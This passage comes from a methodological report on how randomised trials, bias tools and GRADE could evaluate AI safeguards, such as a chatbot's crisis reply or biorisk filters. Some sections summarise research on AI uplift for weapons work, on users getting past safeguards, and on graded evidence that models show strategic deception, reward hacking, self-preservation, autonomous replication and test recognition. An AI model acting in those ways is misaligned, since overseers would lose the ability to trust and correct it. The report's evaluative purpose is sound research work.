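| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Expert ratings of written plans | Material improvement for one of four weapon types |

The laboratory result depends on the nine people who succeeded, four with AI and five without. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without is 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have done anything from cutting success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. A larger share of people with AI kept cells alive and growing (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain that difference.

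The other two studies are weaker experiments. Ten of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study switched between having and not having AI by a fixed rule, and what they learned with AI may have helped them later without it. Gupta and colleagues balanced their groups by experience with AI models, which doesn't protect against other differences as random assignment would. One of their groups wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. No group revised a plan without the model, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

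Despite these weaknesses, the contrast between a fourfold gain at the computer and no clear gain in the laboratory is a serious warning about relying on substitute outcomes. The laboratory result is already out of date, however. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. Wrong advice from the models may explain some of the failures, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

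Earlier trials were smaller. Gupta and colleagues describe one by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without 2023 AI models. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 study, was only a pilot.

### Adding an arm with the safeguard

These trials measure a hazard, namely how much a model adds to what people can already do. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so their result can't show what the classifiers prevent. Testing the classifiers requires a third group that uses the same models with them turned on.

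Suppose that 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 18% with an unprotected model and 8% with a protected one. The unprotected model adds 12 percentage points, and the safeguard removes 10 of them. If the unprotected model adds nothing, the safeguard has nothing to remove, and researchers will learn little from testing the protected one. Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but the study had no unprotected group, so nobody can calculate how much the safeguards held back.

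Amazon came closer to testing a safeguard. After finding that its model improved plans for radiological attacks, the company changed the model's training and content filter. In a second test, the model no longer crossed the threshold. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-after comparison, and regression to the mean could account for part of the change. Randomly assigning new participants to the old or new model and testing both groups at the same time would have been more convincing.

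Studies without participants cannot make up for the lack of randomised trials. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) ran biology questions through six combinations of a model and an added safeguard. Two combinations met the criteria in one test, but both did so because of refusals already built into the Claude model they shared. The added safeguard made no difference in one combination and made the other slightly less selective. A trial could separate the effects of the built-in refusals and the added safeguard by using four groups: neither, refusals only, safeguard only, and both.

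A trial in schools did include the missing arm. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version with safeguards designed for tutoring, and some had neither. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice work, but after it was taken away, they did worse than students who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards largely removed this harm. Lost learning is a milder harm than a suicide attempt, but the same design would work just as well for testing a chatbot's replies to people in distress.

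### Companies' own experiments

Technology companies routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users to see which one people use more. The chatbot company from the earlier example could use the same tools to test its new reply to distressed users. The trial would have to record about 640 suicide attempts in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. The staged release without randomisation would need roughly 2,400, because it also involves comparing each group with its own past.

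The company could learn a good deal even without counting attempts. It could check whether users opened the link to a crisis line, showed signs of distress again the next week, or stopped using the chatbot. With consent, it could interview a random sample from each group a month later.

Published trials of warnings, break reminders or crisis replies in general-purpose chatbots are extremely rare, if any exist. Companies have reasons to keep such results private. If a new reply proved safer, lawyers for a family whose child had received the old one would want the data, and if it proved worse, the company would get bad press. Rivals could also copy a successful design without paying for the research. These concerns don't arise when a trial shows a product's benefits. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students, in which those with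 access to ChatGPT produced better work.

The studies companies publish about dangerous uses are often weak. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found samples that were too small, a lack of control groups, and methods too different to compare. A regulator could require companies to register each safety experiment before it starts, so that outsiders would at least know which results were never published.

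### Problems during the trial

AI models change faster than researchers can run a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the version of the model for the whole study. The result is then easier to interpret, but it may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models, including GPT-5, as they came out. If a new model reaches both groups in a safeguard trial on the same day, the comparison stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions.

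The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, counted four frontier models launched during the trial. It proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This is sensible as long as a company can still strengthen its safeguards after a release, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model.

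Participants also use tools that the researchers did not assign. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. In an ordinary office, far more people would use unassigned tools. Colleagues in different groups may also share what they have learned, which is why the guidelines suggest randomising whole teams. But blocking every other tool can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If a chatbot refuses to help with a fraud, the user may go straight to another chatbot, but a trial that blocks the second one will count the fraud as prevented.

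Researchers should normally analyse people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored the measure. Suppose break reminders cut late-night use by 20% among people who leave them on, but half the users turn them off. The average reduction is then about 10%, which is what the company would achieve by introducing the reminders. Comparing only the people who kept the reminders on with the whole control group would bring back confounding, because those people may have been more careful to begin with.

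Many trials are too small. With 30 people in each group, a study has about a third of a chance of detecting a moderate effect (a difference of 0.4 standard deviations) at the usual standard of p < 0.05, and roughly a 10% chance at the stricter standard of p < 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new claims. The guidelines give the chance as less than 20%, which is too low for the usual standard.

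Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, want trials of dangerous capabilities to keep the usual threshold and have a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to worry about, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Both recommendations make sense, but for different trials. A stricter threshold is appropriate when researchers test a safeguard, because the worse mistake then is to trust one that doesn't work.

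### What a random draw leaves unproved

A well-run trial shows that a measure changed the outcome the researchers counted, among the people they studied. Mukundan and colleagues point out that randomisation cannot establish whether that outcome represents the claimed benefit. If the new crisis reply leads to fewer messages about suicide, users may be feeling better or may have learned not to mention it to the chatbot.

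A trial also tests a model together with the people who use it and their working practices. If doctors who use a diagnostic model make fewer mistakes, that may be because they catch the model's errors, so the result would not justify letting patients use the model without a doctor. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 people in which those with help from an AI model identified medical conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, even though the models did well on their own.

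An average effect also does not apply to everyone. A reply that helps most distressed adults could harm teenagers, and a trial with few teenagers would miss it. To apply the result in another country, a company would need to know why the reply worked. If it worked because users rang a crisis line, it will probably fail in countries where calls to crisis lines go unanswered.

### Withholding a safeguard

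The main ethical objection to these trials is that it seems wrong for a company to keep giving half of its distressed users the old reply just to collect data if it believes the new one will save lives.

The company often doesn't know whether the new reply is better, though the objection assumes it does. Plausible measures can do harm, as roundabouts with cycle lanes did in Belgium. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 university students in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Without a control group, the university might have kept offering the tutor in the belief that it helped students. When experts honestly disagree about which reply is safer, a trial doesn't give either group a reply that anyone knows to be worse.

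A staged release also makes some people wait, whether or not anyone studies it. Choosing at random who gets access first adds no delay if the company was going to take three months anyway, and is arguably fairer than starting with paying subscribers.

These replies do not justify every trial. If a chatbot is giving people clear instructions for suicide because of a software fault, the company should fix it for everyone at once. A trial would also be wrong if it delayed a release that could safely have gone to everyone on the first day, unless real doubt remained about the effect. In such cases the company can compare two promising versions of the safeguard, so that everyone has one.

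Consent is more difficult, because nobody should have to read a consent form in the middle of a crisis. The company would have to ask when people sign up. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* call for ethics review, informed consent and offering the control group access afterwards. The company should also appoint an independent committee to review the results as they arrive and stop the trial if one reply is clearly worse. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that researchers owe participants a rigorous design because field experiments affect them directly. A trial too small to detect a realistic benefit exposes people to risk while producing almost no useful evidence.

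Participants' consent is not enough when a safeguard protects third parties. Someone who agrees to use a model without its biology filters cannot accept the risk for everyone else, so a company could not responsibly switch off those filters for a random half of the public. Hong and colleagues dealt with this problem by using stand-in tasks in a supervised laboratory and asking biosecurity experts to assess the risk of publishing the results.

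## Grading and combining the evidence on AI safety measures

A review of an AI safety measure might find one small trial, a few staged releases, dozens of laboratory tests and many company reports. Reviewers would need a consistent way to decide how far to trust each one. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use GRADE for this purpose, and Cochrane requires it in all its reviews. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out Cochrane's current rules.

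Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately. They might have high certainty that a filter reduces harmful answers and very low certainty that it reduces fraud. They can also have high certainty that a measure does almost nothing.

### Reasons to mark evidence down

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, while evidence from other studies traditionally starts with a low one because the groups being compared may have differed from the beginning. Reviewers then look for five problems and lower the rating one level for each serious problem and two for each very serious one, to a minimum of very low.

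| Problem | What reviewers look for | How it could arise with a filter against fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws that push the estimate in one direction | The company launched the filter first in countries where fraud was already falling |
| Inconsistency | Widely different results that nobody can explain | Fraud halves at one company and does not change at another |
| Indirectness | People, measures, comparisons or outcomes other than those in the question | Researchers counted harmful answers instead of frauds |
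| Imprecision | Few events or a wide confidence interval | The study recorded 22 frauds |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies are missing | Only small studies by the developer have appeared, all of them favourable |

Inconsistent results between studies lower the grade only if reviewers cannot explain them. If a filter works at companies that check whole accounts and fails at companies that check single messages, the reviewers should report a separate result for each group.

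For imprecision, Schünemann and colleagues mention 400 events as a rule of thumb and suggest, as a very rough guide, marking evidence down if the interval extends below a ratio of 0.75 or above 1.25. They make an exception for large studies in which the harm never happens. In nine studies of compression stockings on long flights, none of the 2,821 passengers developed a symptomatic blood clot, and reviewers may have high certainty about such a result. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 940. That may reassure a passenger, but the same rate of harm among 100 million chatbot users would affect about 106,000 people.

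Cochrane's example of suspected publication bias resembles much of the evidence on AI. Fourteen studies of flavonoids as a treatment for haemorrhoids found large apparent benefits, but they included only 1,432 patients in total, and sponsors were heavily involved in most of the studies. Reviewers cannot tell how many studies with disappointing results the sponsors left unpublished.

### Reasons to mark evidence up

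Reviewers can raise the grade of well-conducted non-randomised studies if the effect is large, which usually means a ratio below 0.5 or above 2. A ratio below 0.2 or above 5 counts as very large. For example, cyclists who wore helmets had 69% lower odds of a head injury (odds ratio 0.31, 0.26 to 0.37). Schünemann and colleagues consider this moderate-certainty evidence because no obvious bias could explain such a large difference.

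Waymo's ratio of 0.15 for crashes with a suspected serious injury or death would meet the thresholds for effect size, but the 35% reduction in injuries in London's low-traffic neighbourhoods, a ratio of 0.65, would not. Injuries returned after councils removed some of these schemes, which is better evidence of cause than many larger effects. Reviewers who apply the thresholds mechanically would undervalue this evidence.

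A second reason is a dose-response pattern, in which larger amounts of the measure go with larger effects. In one review, the rate of heart problems was 1.33 times as high among people taking less than 25 mg a day of the painkiller rofecoxib, and 2.19 times as high at larger doses. An AI company could look for such a pattern by running its filter at three levels of strictness.

Reviewers may also raise the grade if every plausible bias would have hidden the effect. Suppose a company gives its new crisis reply first to the users at greatest risk, and they still attempt suicide less often than the other users. Their higher initial risk would then strengthen the case for the reply.

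Harm from a safety measure can sometimes be measured without a comparison group. Schünemann and colleagues point out that people almost never perforate their colon spontaneously, so a large series of patients is enough to show how often colonoscopy causes perforation. Similarly, an automatic ban system is the only possible cause of the bans it issues, so a representative sample of them would show how many innocent users it locks out, though not how much abuse it prevents.

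### Comparing a study with an imagined trial

Cochrane recommends a tool called ROBINS-I for judging bias in non-randomised studies. Reviewers begin by describing a "target trial", the randomised trial that would have answered the same question with the same participants (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study*). This trial doesn't have to be feasible or ethical. It could make people smoke, for example, or randomly assign countries to ban smoking in public. Bias is the systematic difference between the study's result and what a very large, flawless version of the target trial would have found.

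This makes reviewers say exactly what they are comparing. For a law on AI, the target trial might randomly assign countries to pass the law, or companies to obey it. These two trials could have very different results if many companies ignore the law.

For the chatbot company's staged release, chance would decide which countries get the new reply first. Reviewers would compare the real release with that trial in seven areas. The judgements below are illustrative:

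| Area | Question about the staged release | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Would attempts have changed equally in both groups of countries? Only one earlier period is available to check. | Serious |
| Selection of participants | Did the new reply change which users appear in the counts? | Moderate |
| Classification | Do the logs show when each country got the new reply? | Low |
| Departures from the plan | Did the study itself alter the help that users received? | Low |
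| Missing data | Did the company lose track of more users in one group? | Moderate |
| Measurement | Was the company equally likely to hear of an attempt in both groups? | Serious |
| Reporting | Did the company choose its analysis before it saw the results? | Moderate |

The overall risk of bias is at least as high as the risk in the worst area, so this result has a serious risk of bias. Several serious problems together can raise the overall risk to critical, which means the study provides no useful evidence and reviewers should leave it out of any combined estimate.

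Reviewers who use ROBINS-I may start all studies at high, whether or not they are randomised. They should usually then take a non-randomised study down two levels, to low, for confounding and selection. The advantage is that they have to give their reasons, and can take off less if a study has dealt with these problems unusually well. Schünemann and colleagues write that very few such examples exist. The London neighbourhoods might be one. Reviewers must not start at low and then deduct for the lack of randomisation, because that would count the same weakness twice.

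ROBINS-I is still changing. The ROBINS-I V2 development group (2024) released a second version for studies that follow participants over time. It includes algorithms that turn reviewers' answers into a proposed judgement, and a short set of questions for identifying studies at critical risk of bias. *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), the November 2025 edition, covers six areas of bias instead of seven. Even the best rating for confounding now includes the words "except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding".

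Under ROBINS-I, using a substitute outcome does not count as bias if researchers measured it properly. A test of harmful answers can therefore have a low risk of bias and still reveal almost nothing about harm. Reviewers have to account for that weakness when they rate indirectness.

### A protocol for the reply to users in distress

Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024), in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, advise reviewers to look at what kinds of study exist before they write the protocol, but to set its rules without reference to the findings. A protocol for the chatbot example might contain the following:

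| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Population | Users of general-purpose chatbots whose messages show signs of suicidal distress, with separate results for under-18s |
| Measure | A reply that responds to the message, asks about immediate danger, gives a local crisis line and continues the conversation |
| Comparison | A fixed text with a helpline number that closes the subject |
| Outcomes, most important first | Deaths by suicide; suicide attempts; contact with a crisis line or clinician; distress a month later; reliance on the chatbot instead of other people; replies that clinicians judge acceptable |
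| Eligible designs | Randomised trials; controlled before-after studies with at least two sites in each group; interrupted time series with at least three points on each side; case-control studies |
| Confounders to check | Age, country, season, earlier self-harm, amount of use, paid or free account |
| Other changes to check | New crisis-line links, a new model, a switch of sensitive conversations to another model |

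Cochrane allows up to seven outcomes in a review's main table. The quality of replies comes last here because it matters only if it affects the other outcomes. Laboratory tests without users would be eligible only for that outcome.

The protocol should define each eligible study design by what the researchers did, not by its name. It should also have looser eligibility rules for evidence of harms than for evidence of benefits. A coroner's report on one death cannot show that the new reply saves lives, but it might reveal a danger that no trial was large enough to detect.

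Finding the studies would take a lot of work. No database of non-randomised studies compares with Cochrane's register of trials, and Reeves and colleagues say that search filters for them have had limited success. The reviewers would have to search preprint servers, the reports that companies publish with new models, company blogs, regulators' files and court records. They should search by measure rather than by outcome, or they may miss studies of unexpected harms. They should save a copy of every company page, because the company can change or delete it. They should ask each developer for unpublished experiments and name the developers that did not reply.

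### When to combine the results

Reeves and colleagues recommend analysing randomised trials separately from other studies, and keeping very different non-randomised designs apart too. Reviewers should prefer estimates that adjust for confounding, leave out results at critical risk of bias, and use a random-effects analysis unless they have a good reason not to. If the studies are too different to combine, reviewers should plot each result without calculating an overall estimate. Reeves and colleagues expect this to be usual when a review includes non-randomised studies.

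The rules matter because uncontrolled company data can dominate the pooled result. Suppose a randomised trial records 44 suicide attempts with the new reply and 56 with the old one, a ratio of 0.79 (0.53 to 1.17). A large company with no control group reports that attempts fell from 2,500 to 1,500 after it changed its reply, a ratio of 0.60. If reviewers weighted the two results by precision alone, the trial would get less than 3% of the weight and the pooled ratio would be 0.60. In a random-effects analysis, the trial would get about 23% of the weight and the pooled ratio would be 0.64.

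Agreement between studies does not rule this out. If companies all learn about suicide attempts mainly from lawsuits and newspapers, their results may agree closely because they all miss the same cases.

For this review, I² and a recalculation with each study left out in turn would be useful even without a pooled result. The reviewers should also use only one result for each version of a model. Otherwise a company could publish the same experiment in a blog post, a preprint and a model report, and have it counted three times.

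### Rating the evidence such a review might find

The following ratings are an illustration. All the evidence starts at high, as ROBINS-I allows.

| Evidence | Outcome | Levels taken off | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deaths by suicide | – | No rating |
| Randomised trial, ratio 0.79 (0.53 to 1.17) | Suicide attempts | Imprecision, one | Moderate |
| Staged release by country, ratio 0.97 (0.50 to 1.88) | Suicide attempts | Risk of bias, two; imprecision, one | Very low |
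| Company figures before and after, no control group | Suicide attempts | Critical risk of bias, three | Very low |
| Press reports and lawsuits | Suicide attempts | Critical risk of bias, three | Very low |
| The same prompts sent to both versions, rated by clinicians who don't know which is which | Acceptable replies | Indirectness, one, because the prompts were chosen to be difficult | Moderate |

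More data would narrow the interval for the staged release and raise its grade to low, but would not improve the grade of the company's uncontrolled figures, because their main problem is bias. The trial's grade depends on whether the reviewers believe they have seen every trial. If they learned that the company had run three more trials and would not release the results, they should lower the grade to low.

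The starting level for the laboratory test is debatable, because the GRADE rules are meant for studies in which people receive the measure. In this test, each prompt goes to both versions of the chatbot, so the groups cannot differ and a high starting level seems fair. But the moderate grade applies only to the quality of replies. If the reviewers used the test as evidence about suicide attempts, they would take off two levels for indirectness instead of one, and they would still have no rate ratio to report.

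A company could truthfully advertise "moderate-certainty evidence" for its reply even if nobody had measured the reply's effect on deaths. Listing deaths first, even when that row is empty, makes the missing evidence harder to overlook.

### Attempts to review AI evidence

Researchers have started to organise and grade evidence on AI, though the reviews described here do not estimate how much harm any safeguard prevents.

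*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and sorted 815 of them into 23 groups, such as staged deployment, content controls and protection for whistleblowers. The paper defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, but it did not test whether the measures do so. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, so the number of measures in a group mainly shows what these frameworks recommend. The list would be a useful starting point for choosing questions for systematic reviews.

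*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) adapted GRADE to computer experiments and reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, which means choosing which agent, model or part of a model should handle a request. Routing is a way to save computing power, not a safety measure, but the studies resemble tests of safeguards because most compare a new method with older ones on standard sets of questions.

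No standard tool existed for judging bias in such studies, so the reviewers built one. They checked whether each study made a fair comparison, repeated its runs, reported drawbacks as well as benefits, and isolated the effect of the routing. They also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data and whether the study gave enough detail for others to repeat it. A similar tool for safeguards could require researchers to report how many harmless requests a filter refuses as well as how many harmful ones it blocks.

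Of the 2,184 studies with a comparison, 38% had a high risk of bias and 51% a low risk. These overall ratings are lenient because they were not affected by two common problems. Only 25% of studies reported repeated runs or another measure of variation, and 95% of studies built on existing language models did not address leaked questions.

Mai and colleagues did not pool the studies' results because the tests and baselines differed too much. Instead, they counted how many studies reported an improvement, and they gave all their comparisons of methods a grade of low or very low. They state in the methods section that comparisons start at low, but in the table of grades that all ratings start at high. One comparison ended at low despite concerns about both bias and indirectness, which makes sense only if it started higher. Reviewers of AI safety measures should decide on the starting grade before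 they grade anything.

Their results also support including preprints. Studies from named journals and conferences reported better quality more often than preprints did (78.8% against 73.5%), and the difference remained after adjusting for year and type of routing. Leaving out preprints would probably have made the methods look slightly better than they are.

### Grading evidence of a hazard

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence that AI systems have properties that could make developers unable to predict or steer them. It examines 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running).

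Instead of using GRADE, three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Each score was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and they used the majority score. They rated the evidence speculative if it had even one "insufficient". Otherwise, they rated the property weakly plausible or implausible if most scores were "caution", and highly plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable". The direction of the findings determined whether they rated it plausible or implausible.

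Six properties were rated weakly plausible: agency, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward used for training), goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the evidence on it was contradictory. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible.

No study achieved high external validity. Under the scoring rules, a study could still reach the top category with two "reasonable" scores and one "caution". One study reached it for the absence of situational awareness, but none did for the presence of a dangerous property. Uuk and colleagues summarised the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", and stressed that this describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

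Uuk and colleagues reviewed a hazard and deliberately set aside whether safeguards could stop a model from using its abilities. Similarly, a road study might find that drivers fail to notice cyclists at roundabouts without establishing whether a separate cycle path prevents collisions. "Weakly plausible" is therefore not a judgement on monitoring, safety training or any other remedy, nor is it evidence that such remedies are unnecessary.

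The ratings are also fairly fragile. Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, which favours striking demonstrations. Stricter scoring would change the rating for situational awareness to highly implausible, and more generous scoring could change it to weakly plausible. The raters had some access to assessments written by AI models, so their scores were not completely independent.

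The most realistic test of autonomous replication would let a dangerous model try to escape onto the internet, which no responsible researcher would do. A low grade for external validity may therefore reflect the limits of what researchers can safely test, and more funding would not always raise it.

### Changing measures and ageing evidence

GRADE works best when studies test the same measure, but AI safety measures that share a name can differ as much as cycle lanes do. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming" refers to different activities, done by different people, in different documents. The protocol for the distress reply therefore lists the parts of the reply instead of naming it.

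A measure can also change while keeping the same name. A filter may behave differently after the company retrains it, and the same filter may work worse with a more capable model. An AI model may also be out of date before a study of it appears. Age matters less for the cycling studies, many of which were old, because a painted line still does roughly what it did 20 years ago.

For their loss-of-control review, for example, Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and published in October 2026. They acknowledge that the models they covered were a generation behind. In most runs of the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 simulations, GPT-6 Astra noticed that its tool results were fabricated. Recognising a test is only part of situational awareness, but a new review would have to consider this finding, and might well reverse the judgement that situational awareness is weakly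 implausible.

Under GRADE, reviewers can treat old evidence as indirect, because the measure or the model studied differs from the one in use today. However, they should not mark down every old study automatically. A safeguard that has worked about equally well in four successive models will probably work in the fifth, but if a safeguard has been tested in only one, a new model is a good reason to lower the grade by one level. Each grade should therefore include the model version and a date by which the reviewers will check it again.

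Reviews can take much less time than Cochrane's usual two years. Mai and colleagues searched for studies until 25 September 2026 and published two months later. They used AI models to help screen 13,884 records and extract data from the studies. When they checked 150 studies by hand, 96.8% of the extracted entries were correct. The models that Saeri and colleagues tried in 2025 did worse, sometimes inventing, merging or omitting measures. A review of safeguards could use AI for this work, provided that people check a sample and that no developer's evidence is assessed only by that developer's model.

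### Who counts the harm

Nineteen of the 21 studies in the cycling review used records kept by outside bodies, mostly the police, who gain nothing if a new cycle lane looks successful. With AI, the developer often designs the safeguard, decides what counts as a failure, searches its own logs for failures and chooses whether to publish the count.

Selective publication can mislead reviewers even without fraud. Suppose companies run 40 separate experiments on crisis replies that make no difference. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, so on average one will, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. If companies publish only their successes, the few studies that reviewers find will all be favourable.

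No category in GRADE exactly fits the problem of company funding. Reviewers can mark evidence down for risk of bias if the people who judged the replies knew which version produced them, and for publication bias if experiments seem to be missing. But they should not deduct a level for company funding alone. A registered trial with an analysis plan, blinded clinicians and published data could deserve a high grade whoever funded it.

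Outcome data from outside the company would be better still. With users' consent, a hospital or a national statistics office could match trial participants to records of self-harm and return only the totals for each group. The company would never see the medical records, and the people recording the injuries would not know which reply a patient had received. The records would miss untreated attempts, but probably equally in both groups.

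### Whether to exclude uncontrolled studies

Reviewers of AI safety measures will often have to choose between a nearly empty review and one full of weak studies. Reeves and colleagues write that reviewers can accept only strong designs or accept the best designs available, as long as the protocol explains the choice.

The argument for exclusion is that a misleading estimate may do more harm than no estimate. People trust systematic reviews, so they can give a weak estimate more weight because it appears in one. Funders may also think the question has already been answered, making a proper trial less likely. Giving the estimate a low grade offers little protection if readers remember only the number.

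One argument for including weak studies is that companies and governments will make decisions whether or not a review finds strong ones. If reviewers leave the weak studies out, decision-makers may turn to company press releases, which nobody has graded. Exclusion also hides differences between weak studies. A before-after comparison with a year of stable data is more informative than two isolated counts, even if neither has a control group. For serious harms, weak evidence may be enough to act on, particularly if a company can get the same benefit from a safer alternative.

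The disagreement is largely about how people read reviews. Even Cochrane's own plain-language summary of the cycling review left out the uncertainty about cycle routes, which is reason to worry that a minister's briefing on AI could leave out uncertainty too.

The best compromise for AI is probably to put uncontrolled studies in a separate section, with the result and main weakness of each, and leave them out of every pooled estimate and headline. For studies at critical risk of bias, the section should describe only what someone tried and what harms they noticed. This section might make up most of the review at first. It would show companies which widely used safeguards have no controlled study, and so where a staged release or a trial would be most useful.

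## Expert judgement and decisions made before the evidence is in

Companies and governments must decide on many safeguards that nobody has tested in a controlled study, and they often begin by asking experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about 27 measures that a developer could take. The survey was sent to 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, and 76 completed it.

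The respondents said how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The eight measures that did best overall were:

| Measure | Experts who agreed, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
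| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Audit by outsiders before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that halt development | 51–78% |

Almost two thirds of the experts put outside audits among the ten measures they would choose, and at least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

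These percentages measure how many experts agreed, not how large an effect they expected. If every respondent believed that incident reporting would prevent a small but worthwhile 2% of harm, agreement would be 100%. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. The survey did not cover cost. As Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, real companies and regulators may achieve much less.

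The respondents also may not represent the field. When 80% of them agree, that is 61 people, or a fifth of those invited. People from industry made up 17% of the invited experts but only 8% of the respondents (six people). The survey is also somewhat circular, because one reason for including a measure was that experts had recommended it before.

The survey is still a reasonable guide to what researchers should test first, and the written comments are more useful for this than the percentages. Respondents warned that auditors have no standard methods and may miss slow-moving risks, and that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it. Several suggested randomised comparisons of models already in use.

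### Experts estimate the size of the effect

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, those who knew the subject estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming that nobody took further measures against AI risks, and another assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

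| Risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

Each ratio in the last column compares two averages of expert opinion, not two observed rates. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so one expert may have imagined mandatory audits and another a voluntary code. They also did not ask the experts which measures would work. The table shows at most that these experts expect some unspecified set of measures to roughly halve the worst risks.

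The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about specific measures. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By this estimate, the two measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

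Nobody can check that figure against actual epidemics, because they are too rare. A risk of 1.25% a year means one epidemic every 80 years on average, and a risk of 0.4% means one every 250 years.

### Checking experts against results

Researchers can check how accurately the same kinds of expert predict events that happen sooner. In the biorisk study, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

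Experts made the opposite mistake about the randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected 77 forecasts before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Forecasters | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
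| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the internet-only group was not bad, since the trial's result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The forecast for the AI group was much too high, because the compatible range for that group is only about 2% to 13%. The virologists knew most about the work and made the worst forecasts, although there were so few of them that the gap could be due to chance.

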